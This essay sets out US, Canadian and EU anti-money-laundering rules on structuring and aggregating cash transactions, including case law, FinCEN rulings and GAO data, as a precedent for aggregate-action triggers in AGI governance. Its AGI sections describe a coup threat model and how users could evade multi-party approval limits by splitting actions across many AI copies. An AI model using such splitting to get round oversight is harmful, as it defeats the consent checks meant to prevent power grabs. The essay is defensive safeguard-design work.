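# Anti-money-laundering structuring rules as a precedent for aggregate-action triggers in AGI governance

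## Cash reports, split deposits and the question they raise for AGI

Banks in the United States must report to the Treasury when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in one business day. This duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, as amended. Despite its name, the Act requires banks to keep records and give some of them to the government. It became the foundation of American law against money laundering, the practice of disguising where the proceeds of crime came from. Because the limit is fixed, a customer can stay under it by splitting one large deposit into several small ones, which American law calls structuring. Since January 1987, structuring to evade the report has been a crime, even if the money is lawful.

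Any rule with a numerical limit has this weakness. A rule that required several people to approve the most consequential uses of a very capable AI system would have it too, since a user might avoid the approval needed for one large action by getting the same result from many small ones. The cash rules provide more than fifty years of experience with the problem.

### The 1970 Act and its report

Congress passed the Act in October 1970 after reports of people bringing bags of cash of doubtful origin into banks, according to the IRS examiner manual *Bank Secrecy Act History and Law* (2025). Legislators also worried about Americans who hid money in secret foreign accounts. Banks, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Act as an invasion of privacy, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974).

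The Court's opinion also describes the older system, in which Treasury regulations for nearly thirty years told banks to report cash transactions that, in the bank's own judgement, went beyond the customary conduct of the customer's business. Congress wanted "more definite standards", so the Treasury required banks to report any deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other transfer of more than $10,000 in currency. A clerk can apply that rule without forming an opinion of the customer.

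Banks report this information on a currency transaction report (CTR). It identifies the person who brought or collected the cash and anyone for whom that person was acting, gives the amount and kind of transaction, and names the institution. In a 1987 notice, the predecessor of FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, told firms to also record an identifying number, such as that of a licence or credit card. The bank has fifteen days to file, and the transaction goes ahead in the meantime. Since 2012 banks have had to file electronically with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act. Filing a CTR is not an accusation, and a great many CTRs describe ordinary business.

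Only the bank files the report. The statute allowed the Treasury to demand reports from any participant in a transaction, but the Treasury's regulation put the duty on financial institutions alone. Fifteen years later, that choice nearly defeated the government's case against people who split their cash.

### Why a fixed limit invites splitting

Banks must file a currency transaction report (CTR) for a cash deposit over $10,000. The threshold is public, cash is easy to divide, and each bank sees only its own transactions. Under the CTR form's instructions in the 1980s, banks were to treat several transactions by one person on one day as a single transaction, but only if they were aware of them. A customer could therefore avoid a report by splitting the cash into smaller deposits on different days or at different banks.

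American law had long treated splitting a payment to stay under a threshold as legitimate. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a structuring case, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg quoted an example the Court had given in 1873. Bank checks for twenty dollars or more carried a two-cent stamp tax, so a careful man who owed twenty dollars wrote two checks for ten and paid no tax. The 1873 Court called this a device to avoid the duty and said he had every right to use it.

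Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting in *Ratzlaf*, rejected the comparison between splitting deposits and tax planning. Legislators expect people to plan around the categories and thresholds in tax law, which still raises money when they do. A reporting rule produces only information, so a customer who successfully splits a deposit to avoid it takes away everything the rule was meant to produce. Blackmun was surely right about that harm, but it did not settle whether the customer had broken the law, and courts disagreed on that question before 1986.

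### Prosecuting splitters without a law against splitting

The Justice Department's *Investigation and Prosecution of Illegal Money Laundering*, a guide from October 1983, describes the Act as poorly understood and little used since its passage. When prosecutors did pursue customers who split their cash, they had difficulty because only the bank had a duty to report, and a bank that didn't know about the split had no reason to think it had to file a report.

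One early case avoided the difficulty because the person who split the cash was a bank insider. In 1979 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a bank chairman who had broken a $45,000 cash transaction into five bundles of $9,000 to help finance a drug operation. To prosecute ordinary customers, who held no such position of trust, the government combined two general criminal statutes. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who conceals a material fact from a federal agency by a "trick, scheme, or device". Section 2(b) treats a person who causes someone else to commit an offence as if that person had committed it directly.

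The leading case was *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983). The defendant had used about $185,200 in cash to buy about 21 cashier's checks, which banks draw on their own funds, each for less than $10,000. He bought them under various names, some of them false. He argued that he could not have concealed anything because he had no legal duty to report his own transactions. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument. It held that it was enough that he knew of the banks' duty to report and set out to stop them from performing it.

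The Justice Department's *Jaime Florez, Petitioner v. United States of America*, a January 1988 brief to the Supreme Court, defended this theory with a case from 1937. In that case, a bank teller had held back deposit slips, which led an innocent bookkeeper to make false entries, and the Supreme Court held the teller responsible for them. The brief argued that a customer who keeps a bank ignorant is likewise responsible for the missing report. Florez had spread cash among the branches of three Florida banks on single days in 1985, with more than $10,000 in total going to each bank each day. He received two consecutive five-year prison terms.

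Other courts disagreed. In *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), the First Circuit reversed the conviction of a defendant who had bought three checks from one Boston bank on 13 November 1980, for more than $25,000 in all, and nine more between 18 November and 1 December for another $75,000. None exceeded $10,000. The judges pointed out that the Treasury could have required customers to report and had decided not to. They also cited a 1981 report to Congress by the Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office. It found that the regulations did not specifically prohibit dividing a large transaction and that the Treasury had known of flaws in them since 1975. The court held that punishing a customer under these regulations denied him fair warning, and said the government should state "in plain language" if it wanted customers to disclose that they were splitting transactions.

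A concurring judge in *Anzalone* drew a distinction that the majority passed over, between purchases made on one day and purchases spread over several. On 13 November the defendant had bought three checks for $8,500 each, two from different tellers at one branch and one from another branch of the same bank. Together these purchases were reportable, so the bank had a duty to report them and the defendant was arguably hiding that duty from it. The defendant made the later purchases on separate days, which kept any duty from arising, and the judge could not see how buying one check on Monday and another on Tuesday should lead to jail. The government's analogy with the bookkeeper is weak for these later purchases because the bookkeeper had made false entries, while a bank that sells one $8,500 check in a day omits no required report.

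The Eleventh Circuit itself took a narrower view when the transactions were all at different banks. In *U.S. v. Denemark* (1986), it held that a defendant who had agreed to buy a house in Tampa for $155,000 did not violate section 1001 by carrying out 14 cash transactions at 14 banks. By the time of the *Florez* brief, the Justice Department could cite appeals courts covering New York, Denver and Atlanta in its support. It had to concede that those covering Boston, Chicago, St. Louis and San Francisco had ruled the other way, so the same transactions could lead to a conviction in New York but not in Boston.

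### Congress makes structuring a crime

Congress settled the matter in October 1986 with the Money Laundering Control Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Money Laundering Crimes Act of 1986* (1986), the report on an earlier version of the bill, says that the new provision would write *Tobon-Builes* into the statute and override *Anzalone*, *Denemark* and a similar Ninth Circuit decision.

The drafters left the reporting duty with the banks, though the most obvious route was to extend it to customers, and made it a crime to act for the purpose of evading a report. The new section forbade three things when done for that purpose: causing a bank to fail to file, causing it to file a false or incomplete report, and structuring a transaction "with one or more domestic financial institutions". The quoted words covered deposits spread across several banks, such as the fourteen in *Denemark*. The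 offence also applied whether or not any single transaction was reportable, so it no longer depended on the bank having missed a duty to report. This answered the concurring judge in *Anzalone*.

In an example from the Senate Judiciary Committee, a person with $18,000 in cash is liable for buying two $9,000 cashier's checks, at two banks or on two days, with the specific intent that no bank file a report. Someone who makes the same purchases for any other reason is not liable, even though the transactions look identical to the teller. A person who splits $2,000 into four parts is not liable either, because the whole sum would not have been reportable. The Supreme Court later divided in *Ratzlaf* over how much the customer must know about the law, and Congress amended the statute in response.

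There was also a practical reason to cover attempts. Under the old law, no violation occurred until the bank's fifteen-day filing deadline had passed without a report, and the Committee observed that the launderers might have fled by then. If the bank noticed the split and filed correctly, the customer had arguably done nothing wrong.

Someone still has to notice the crime, and a successful split produces no CTR. The Federal Reserve's *Bank Secrecy Act Manual* (1997) reprints a Treasury ruling on this situation. A customer's purchases of cashier's checks had made a bank suspicious but never exceeded $10,000 in one business day. The bank did not have to file a CTR, though its supervising agency might require it to submit a criminal referral. In 1992 Congress added a general requirement to report suspicious activity, according to a FinCEN timeline. The form for this is now the suspicious activity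 report (SAR).

American law therefore protects the $10,000 threshold in three ways. The CTR is a bright-line report that depends only on the sum. The structuring offence punishes customers who deliberately stay below that sum. The SAR relies on the bank's judgement that something looks wrong, and the duty to file one can arise below $10,000. The SAR resembles what the Treasury asked of banks before 1970, when Congress found judgement too vague a standard and asked for a firmer one. After about two decades of experience with the firmer standard, Congress restored judgement alongside it.

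### From cash to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group or even one person could use such systems to take over a state, including an established democracy. Today, a dictator still depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and enough of them can refuse to cooperate. An AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove that obstacle. The report also warns that the leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, and that a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or break into computers.

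Forethought wants developers to set rules that stop AI systems from assisting a coup, and to audit those systems for secret loyalties. It also proposes spreading access and control more widely. Developers should share capabilities with several independent parties, disclose how they use their computing power, and build security that holds even against their own senior executives. Governments should buy military AI from more than one provider, and no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Multi-party approval is a similar safeguard, requiring several independent people or bodies to consent to certain uses of an AI system, much as some companies require two signatures on a large check. The approvers would restore some of the ability to refuse that automation removes.

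Such a rule must say which uses need approval. Suppose a defence ministry lets one official take command of up to 100 autonomous drones at a time and requires three outside bodies to approve anything larger. An official who wants 1,000 drones can make ten transfers of 100 without outside approval, much as a depositor can split cash to stay below a reporting threshold. Forethought's principle refers to "enough" military systems to stage a coup, which is a total that no single transfer comes near.

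An aggregate-action trigger is a rule that applies once several related actions, added together, pass a limit that none of them passes alone. The CTR's daily total is a simple example. Two cash deposits of $6,000 at the same bank on the same day lead to a report, although neither would alone. The equivalent for the drones would be to count everything already under the official's command before allowing the next transfer.

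Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, but argues that no one person could remove others, such as government oversight. Splitting a project into smaller requests is harder to notice than removing a safeguard, because the approval rule stays in force and the log contains only requests that complied with it. Splitting could also take far less effort than it did for the man who had to visit 14 banks. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of systems as capable as a human expert. A user with even a small share of those copies could divide a project among thousands of them.

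Two differences from banking make the AI problem harder. First, many requests to an AI system have no common unit. Dollars can be added up, and so can drones, but nobody can sum a legal memorandum, a map of a computer network and a list of army officers to see whether they pass a limit. Second, a CTR never stops a deposit, so when a customer slips below the threshold, the Treasury doesn't receive a report, but investigators may still trace the money later from the bank's other records. When a user of an AI system slips below an approval threshold, the action has been carried out without the consent that the rule required.

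## How separate transactions are added together

An aggregation rule specifies which separate transactions a bank must count as one. The United States had no clear rule of this kind until 1987. Before then, the Treasury's regulation referred to "each" deposit or withdrawal over $10,000. The instructions on the CTR form had told banks since 1980 to combine a customer's transactions, but in 1986 a senior IRS official told a House subcommittee that the regulation did not require it.

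In April 1987, the Treasury added a sentence to the regulation that expressly required aggregation. Judge Bownes's opinion for the First Circuit in *United States v. Bank of New England*, issued two months later, quotes the new sentence in a footnote. The sentence's main wording is still in force as *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

### The American rule, condition by condition

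A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and either the cash in or the cash out totals more than $10,000 during one business day.

For this purpose, a bank includes all of its domestic branches, so deposits at opposite ends of the country are added together. It also includes any facility, wherever located, that holds records of those branches' transactions, so a bank can't treat its own data centre as a separate institution. Transactions at another bank are totalled separately.

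The words "by or on behalf of" cover both the person who hands over the cash and the person it is for. The bank keeps separate totals for cash coming in and cash going out, and doesn't add them together or subtract one from the other. FinCEN's ruling *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003) applies these rules to money transfers. A customer gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same licensed company on the same day and asks them to wire it. The company has taken in $14,000 from one customer, whether the money goes to one recipient or two. If a single recipient then collects the $14,000 in cash, that is a separate cash-out transaction and needs its own CTR.

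The last condition is that the transactions fall on the same business day. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, that means a day on which the bank routinely posts that kind of transaction to customers' accounts, according to *It Was a Good (Business) Day*, an article from the banking-software company Temenos. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count toward the next business day.

The whole rule fits into one formula. For a bank *b*, a person *p* and a business day *d*, let *K* be the set of cash transactions that happened at any domestic branch of *b*, that count towards day *d*, and that *b* knows were by or on behalf of *p*. Then:

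> The bank files a CTR if (sum of cash in over *K*) > $10,000 or (sum of cash out over *K*) > $10,000.

Suppose one customer moves $6,000 and then $5,000, in five different ways:

| How the cash moves | What the bank counts | CTR? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits at two branches of one bank on one day | $11,000 in | Yes, if the bank knows that both belong to one person |
| Deposits at one bank on Tuesday and Wednesday | $6,000 in, then $5,000 in | No, because each day has its own total |
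| Deposits at two banks on one day | $6,000 in at one bank, $5,000 in at the other | No, because each bank has its own total |
| A $6,000 deposit and a $5,000 withdrawal at one bank on one day | $6,000 in and $5,000 out | No, because neither total exceeds $10,000 |
| Deposits at one bank on Saturday and the following Monday | $11,000 in | Yes, on the same condition about knowledge, because Saturday's deposit counts on the next business day |

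A business day can differ from a calendar day, so the bank adds the Saturday and Monday deposits together even though they are two days apart. If a customer deposits $6,000 at the counter on Monday afternoon and $5,000 in the night safe that evening, the deposits fall on different business days and the bank does not add them together. The total must also be more than $10,000, so the bank files no report for two $5,000 deposits made at the same counter within an hour.

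A customer can therefore deposit up to $10,000 per bank per business day without a CTR. Using three banks over five business days, a customer could deposit $150,000. Spreading the cash out to avoid the report is a crime, but the aggregation rule itself will not flag the deposits.

### Deciding who counts as one person

Aggregation is easy when one person makes all the transactions. In an example from FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), someone deposits $5,000 in cash into a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 in cash into an employer's business account. If the bank knows that the same person made both deposits, it must file a CTR for $11,000 and identify both the person and the employer as the parties on whose behalf the deposits were made. The bank does not need to find any other link between the deposits.

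Companies are harder because one owner can have several and send a different employee to the bank for each. FinCEN's ruling *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001) concerned the main owner of three businesses that sold and serviced cash machines. Each business had its own tax number and bank account, and its employees withdrew cash throughout the day. But when one account ran short, the money came from whichever account had enough, and a single account paid the wages for all three businesses. FinCEN concluded that the businesses were not separate in practice and that the bank should add their withdrawals together. It also said that common ownership alone would not have been enough.

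Banks asked for guidance that went beyond Mr. Smith's circumstances, and FinCEN's 2012 document turned the reasoning into a presumption. A bank presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent persons, even if they have the same owner. Evidence can overturn this presumption, for example if the companies share staff and an address, or if one company's account repeatedly pays another's expenses or the owner's personal bills. In FinCEN's example, a bank has already decided that two companies with the same owner are not independent. Their employees deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, so the bank files one CTR for $11,000 that lists both companies.

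FinCEN says there are "no universal rules" for when a bank should add together the transactions of separate companies. The bank decides from what it learns in the ordinary course of business and has no duty to investigate further. Once it decides that companies belong together, it adds up their transactions "going forward", so the decision does not apply to cash it has already handled.

The presumption that businesses with a common owner are separate leaves a gap. An owner of three companies with separate staff and books can deposit $9,000 through each on the same day, $27,000 in all, without triggering a CTR. But the opposite presumption would combine the deposits of independent businesses merely because they shared an owner. FinCEN's choice at least makes evasion expensive, since keeping companies separate requires spending on wages, rent and bookkeeping. A rule for AI systems could not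 rely on that expense, because ten accounts with an AI provider may cost little more to run than one. Software can also keep those accounts strictly separate, which Mr. Smith's businesses did not do with their bank accounts.

### What a bank knows

Whether a bank must add transactions together depends on what the bank knows, but the rule for banks doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another, and neither teller hears about the other deposit, no one at the bank knows that the customer has brought in $11,000.

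In the 2003 money-transfer ruling, neither agent knew about the other's $7,000 payment, but the company that licensed them knew about both. FinCEN treated the agents as part of the company and made the company responsible for filing because it knew about both payments. This approach settles who must file only when one party knows about all the transactions.

The casino rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 31.1021.313 Aggregation*, is more detailed. A casino adds up cash over a "gaming day" instead of a business day, and the law treats it as knowing whatever any owner, officer, director or employee knows through the job. This includes what they learn from examining the books, logs and computer files that the casino keeps to comply with the law or run its business. If a back-office clerk sees from the day's records that one gambler bought chips for cash at three tables, the law treats the casino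 as knowing it too, even if no dealer noticed.

The casino rule refers to knowledge gained from *examining* the records, so a casino whose staff never looked at them could argue that it had learned nothing from them. A stricter rule would hold an institution responsible for any connection its records would reveal, whether or not anyone had checked.

*Bank of New England* partly settled how banks must add separate transactions together. James McDonough, a regular customer at the bank's Prudential Branch, withdrew cash from corporate accounts there several times a month. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single lump of cash. The bank filed no CTRs on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted the bank on 31 counts.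 It acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers who were accused of helping the bank withhold the reports.

The bank argued on appeal that McDonough had made several small withdrawals at a time, and that the regulation then in force didn't clearly require banks to add them up. Bownes replied that each visit was a single transaction, because the regulation defined a transaction as a physical transfer of currency and McDonough had received one transfer per visit, however many checks he used. The case is therefore not a precedent for adding transactions together, and the court expressly left open whether the regulation covered visits to several branches.

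The court did add together what the bank's employees knew. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know" within the scope of their jobs. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, then the bank knew all three. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for having poor internal communications. Bownes upheld the instruction because large companies divide knowledge among their employees along with the work. If a company could plead ignorance whenever no single employee knew every part, it would benefit from keeping its employees uninformed.

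Lawyers now call this the collective knowledge doctrine. The judge's example concerned employees who each knew part of the *law*. The facts about McDonough were never divided among employees, because the teller who paid him saw the whole sum every time. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether the doctrine also applies to two tellers at two branches who each saw half of an $11,000 deposit, though extending it to them is a natural step.

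To convict the bank, the government had to prove willfulness as well as knowledge. It could do this by showing that an employee acted willfully or that the bank as an organisation showed "flagrant" indifference to its duties. The government had good evidence of willfulness. A memo in May 1983 had reminded all branch managers and head tellers to combine a customer's transactions over the day. A former teller testified that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff speculated that he was a bookmaker. A bank whose branches had innocently failed to share information about a customer's transactions would have had a much stronger defence.

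The case also involved a second running total. At the time, failing to file was normally a misdemeanour with a maximum fine of $1,000, but it became a felony with a maximum fine of $500,000 if it was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in any twelve-month period. Appeals courts disagreed about which violations became felonies once the total passed $100,000. The Ninth Circuit counted only the later ones, which would have made 21 felonies in this case. Bownes followed the Eleventh Circuit, which counted every violation in the pattern, including the earlier ones, and this made 31.

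Anyone who writes an aggregate-action trigger has to decide how to handle earlier actions, because most of a series of AI actions may be complete by the time it passes the limit. A court can reclassify a customer's earlier transactions, but people whose consent is required can only refuse actions that haven't happened yet.

### Canada's 24 hours

Other countries use different periods and different ways of linking transactions. The Government of Canada's *Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) and Terrorist Financing Regulations* (2002) combine cash receipts that total 10,000 Canadian dollars or more within 24 consecutive hours, so two deposits of $5,000 are enough. The business has to know that the payments were made by or on behalf of the same person, or for the same beneficiary. Because a shared beneficiary is enough, a bank that sees five strangers pay cash into one account does not have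 to work out whether they were acting for the account holder.

The "24 consecutive hours" rule doesn't cover every pair of deposits made less than a day apart. In draft guidance, FINTRAC (2023), the Canadian agency that receives the reports, told businesses to set the start and end of their own 24-hour window and to treat each window independently. If a bank's cash window runs from 8 p.m. to 7:59 p.m. the next day, and a customer deposits $6,000 at 7:30 p.m. and $5,000 an hour later, the deposits fall into different windows and the bank doesn't add them together.

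If the limit is *L*, any fixed window lets a customer move almost 2*L* within minutes by acting just before and just after the boundary. A rolling window keeps the customer below *L* in any 24-hour period, but the bank must recalculate the total for the previous 24 hours at every new transaction. One advantage of Canada's fixed window over the American business day is that customers may not know where the boundary is, because each business sets its own in its internal procedures and can use different windows for cash and for wire transfers.

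Canada's linking test has a gap too. In one of FINTRAC's examples, Martha deposits $9,000 into Mike's account, and Iris deposits $4,000 into Tom's account on Martha's behalf. FINTRAC tells the bank not to combine the deposits into a $13,000 total, because Martha made the first herself and Iris made the second for her. The American phrase "by or on behalf of any person" could be read to cover both roles.

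Linking transactions by several criteria can also make the same money appear in two reports. FINTRAC describes a customer called Ted who deposits $8,000 into his own account and $6,000 into Sally's, while Sally deposits $5,000 into Ted's. The bank must file one report on the $14,000 that Ted deposited and another on the $13,000 that Ted's account received. Both reports include Ted's $8,000, so together they total $27,000, although only $19,000 in cash was deposited.

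### The European Union's linked transactions

The European Union relies less on arithmetic and more on judgement. Under a 2024 regulation, a business must carry out a know-your-customer check when it handles a one-off transaction of €10,000 or more, counting linked transactions as one. Lower limits apply to some sectors. *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships, occasional transactions* (2026), a consultation paper from AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, defines linked transactions as two or more transactions within a given period that have an "identical or similar origin, destination and purpose" or share some other relevant feature.

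The draft lists signs that businesses must consider. Some concern the people involved, such as family ties, a business partnership or a shared parent company. Others concern behaviour, such as when customers enter a currency exchange together and seem to be coordinating, several payments relate to one invoice, or different customers use the same internet address or device. AMLA included the shared device because of schemes in which many payers send small amounts to many recipients, and no payer or recipient comes near the limit. The American and Canadian tests would miss such a scheme unless the bank found out that the payers were acting for one person.

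Transactions can count as linked without any of these signs, and a business that finds one does not have to conclude that the transactions are linked. Businesses must use information that they have or ought to have, but need not collect more just for this test. AMLA decided against writing detailed criteria for each sector, partly because precise rules might be easier to get around.

Industry groups objected to the problems that this vagueness would cause. EBF (2026), the European Banking Federation, said that the draft created "significant legal and operational uncertainty" and asked for the criteria to serve as risk indicators, not automatic triggers. The draft already says that no criterion is automatic, which partly answers this complaint, but a bank could still learn only afterwards that its supervisor would have linked two payments. GDF (2026), a crypto industry body, argued that a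 shared internet address or device should never link transactions without at least one further sign of a common origin, destination or purpose. This seems right for internet addresses, since everyone in an office or a student residence may share one. However, the requirement would also help a careful group that shares equipment but leaves no other trace, which is the kind of group AMLA had in mind.

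The EU draft also varies the period by sector. Most businesses would look for linked transactions within a "short timeframe" that suits their own trade. Currency exchanges, money-transfer firms and some crypto services would have to consider a rolling month, because supervisors had found these sectors had particular trouble identifying such links.

A monthly limit catches far more patient splitting than a daily one. A customer who stays just under a $10,000 daily limit every business day can move about $210,000 in a month with 21 business days, but only about $10,000 under a rolling monthly limit of the same size. The longer window also catches people who are not splitting transactions to avoid the limit. EU law sets a limit of €1,000 for many money transfers, and a worker who sends €300 home every week passes it in the fourth week. This is tolerable because the result is an identity check,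 which the firm may not need to repeat in full. The burden would be much harder to justify if every such month led to a report to the authorities or required approval from three outside bodies.

The draft also has a test for these sectors that counts transactions instead of adding up their value. A firm must consider whether a customer has carried out three or more transactions within any twelve months. If so, this points to a continuing business relationship, and a firm in such a relationship must check the customer's identity whatever the amounts. Splitting a payment into smaller pieces therefore makes the test more likely to apply. A similar rule could count requests to an AI system even when they can't be measured in a common unit. The drawback is that the test treats three trivial transactions the same as three large ones.

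## Where the reporting threshold is set

The Treasury set the CTR threshold at $10,000 in 1972 and has never changed it. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). By then, inflation had lowered the threshold's real value by more than 85%, to about $1,370 in 1972 dollars, without any decision by the Treasury.

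When the Supreme Court upheld the reporting rule in 1974, it described the transactions banks had to report as abnormally large. Many reported transactions are now routine. Among currency transaction reports (CTRs) that give the customer's line of business, the most common businesses are grocery and convenience stores, restaurants and bars, and gas stations.

### What happened when the threshold stayed put

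GAO analysed FinCEN's data on the roughly 167 million CTRs that financial institutions filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. It also surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports, and 197 agencies replied. It interviewed investigators, privacy groups, trade bodies and 13 banks and credit unions.

Annual CTR filings rose by about 62%, from 12.9 million in 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. If the threshold had kept up with prices, institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer CTRs in every year from 2014. Inflation was probably not the only cause of the growth, since some bankers told GAO that software now finds combined deposits that tellers used to miss.

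Even a much smaller increase, from $10,000 to $20,000, would have reduced the number of CTRs filed in 2023 by 65%.

Banks may exempt some customers from CTRs, including government bodies, listed companies and certain other businesses. In principle, exemptions could remove many routine reports without changing the threshold. But large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely used them, because an exemption took more time, cost more and carried more legal risk than filing. A bank can break the rules by wrongly exempting a customer, but not by filing an unnecessary report.

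The threshold also creates work for banks below $10,000, because they may have to add a small deposit to later ones. One large bank told GAO that it recorded who handed over the cash in transactions of $500 or more, in case the day's total passed $10,000. Three other large banks interpreted the same rules differently and recorded nothing about that person for transactions below the threshold.

### How much investigators use the reports

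Over the ten years, law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of the CTRs through FinCEN's search portal. The total share accessed is probably higher, because some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems, and GAO had no ten-year total covering both routes. In fiscal year 2023 alone, agencies accessed about four million of the ten years' reports through the two routes, or less than 3%.

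Recorded access also differs from use. An investigator can download up to 5,000 reports from the portal at once, and the system counts them all as accessed even if nobody reads them. An investigator can also read a report's main details in a list of search results without opening it, and the system doesn't record that as access.

Investigators mainly use CTRs as a database to look up suspects' names, and nobody knows in advance which names will matter, so a low rate of access doesn't by itself show that most CTRs are useless. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96% of agencies had used CTRs in the previous three years, and 47% searched them as standard practice in every case. The agencies valued the account details most.

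The survey also suggests that many agencies could manage without CTRs. About 90% said they could have used SARs instead, and 64% said they could have done so with similar efficiency. Cases do not often start with a CTR. The IRS's criminal investigation branch, one of the few agencies that keep count, opened about 35 cases a year from CTRs between 2020 and 2022.

### The case for and against a higher threshold

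The argument for raising the threshold rests mainly on cost. FinCEN's estimates imply that a CTR costs about $3.40 to file. Some bankers told GAO that this was reasonable, but others put the cost at $10 to $81, because managers and compliance staff have to review the reports too. At those rates, the 20.9 million CTRs in 2023 would have cost between $71 million and $1.7 billion. That range is too wide to settle whether the system is worth its cost.

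Law enforcement agencies mostly want to keep the threshold where it is. An estimated 76% told GAO that raising it would harm their ability to fight crime, though the agencies do not pay for the filing. Homeland Security investigators also said that a higher threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the threshold.

GAO's data on transaction size support the agencies more than the headline figures do. In 2023 agencies accessed 3.4% of the reports on amounts above $50,000 and 2.2% of those on smaller amounts, which is not a large difference. A $20,000 threshold would have removed 65% of the filings, but because small reports are so numerous, it would also have removed more than half of the reports that agencies accessed.

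The type of institution better predicted which reports investigators wanted. Agencies accessed nearly 10% of recent CTRs from money services businesses, which cash checks, exchange currency and transfer money, but only 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions. GAO recommended that FinCEN study which reports go unread, then reduce the number of unused reports by raising the threshold or widening the exemptions. It also recommended dropping little-used fields from the form, clarifying the aggregation rule and setting measurable goals for CTRs. FinCEN agreed to all of these recommendations, but IRS investigators objected to the suggestion that a higher threshold would do no harm.

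Six of the 13 banks and credit unions said the most helpful change would be to send FinCEN data on every cash transaction, without a separate report. This would remove the threshold and the incentive to stay below it, but it would greatly reduce customers' privacy. An AI provider could similarly log every request and use a numerical limit only to decide when a person must give approval. Splitting a task into smaller requests could still avoid the need for approval, but all the requests would be logged.

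### Pressure on the Treasury to raise it

Congress ordered the Treasury to review the threshold and report by January 2022, but the Treasury had not reported by July 2024. In October 2025, Republican senators introduced the STREAMLINE Act, which would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (Sen. Kennedy's office, *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape*, 2025). The new threshold would be less than half the 1972 threshold in today's dollars.

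A House committee approved a separate bill in January 2026. Its sponsor, Rep. Barry Loudermilk, argued that inflation had filled the system with ordinary transactions (statement from Loudermilk's office, *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, 2026). The committee sent the bill to the full House in March, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*.

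FinCEN could change the $10,000 threshold without a new law, because a regulation sets it. In June 2026 two senior House Republicans urged it to do so in a letter that the law firm Orrick summarises in *House Financial Services Committee Republicans urge FinCEN to finalize BSA rule* (2026). The letter cited GAO's 5.4% figure and put the cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion a year. That estimate covers far more than CTRs. Even at $81 each, the 21.5 million CTRs the letter cited for 2025 would have cost about $1.7 billion.

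*US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, about the reporting thresholds in July. Gacki replied that top Treasury officials were discussing the thresholds, although FinCEN had left them out of a related rule proposal. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds that would take account of how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). This could spare a shop that has used the same bank for twenty years from some reports, but it would also make old accounts more valuable to launderers, who could buy them or pay their owners to deposit cash.

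A fixed limit in an AI rule would probably become weaker over time, whereas inflation makes a fixed cash threshold stricter because each dollar buys less. AI systems tend to become more capable, so each unit under the limit can do more. If a later model of drone does the work of ten earlier ones, an official limited to 100 drones commands ten times as much force as before. Unlike the banks that complain about the cash threshold, the official would have no reason to complain about the outdated limit.

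### Cutting the threshold to $200

In 1988 Congress gave the Treasury power to require extra reports in a particular area, because launderers were keeping their transactions below $10,000. These geographic targeting orders last up to 180 days and can be renewed. The Treasury originally planned to send each order to selected institutions by registered mail, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026). Institutions would normally have to keep the order secret because, as the Treasury explained in 1989, criminals who learned where it applied "merely will move on to another non-targeted branch".

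In March 2025, FinCEN ordered every money services business in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to file a CTR on cash transactions above $200. The ZIP codes were in Texas and California and had more than a million residents. They did not form a continuous area, and some were surrounded by ZIP codes the order did not cover.

One of the businesses was Novedades y Servicios, a small San Diego shop that usually had one person on duty. It had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, so it had never filed a CTR. The order covered at least 99% of its transactions. The shop estimated that, at 25 minutes each, the reports would take more than 14 extra hours a day. With software that cut the time to four minutes, they would still have taken almost five hours a day.

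The shop and its owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, sued, and a federal judge blocked the order in the San Diego area after about a week. The Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction 2–1 on 13 July 2026. Judge Lucy Koh wrote for the majority that the 1988 law allowed FinCEN to issue orders about particular parties, but that this one was probably a general rule, which would have required FinCEN to ask for public comment first.

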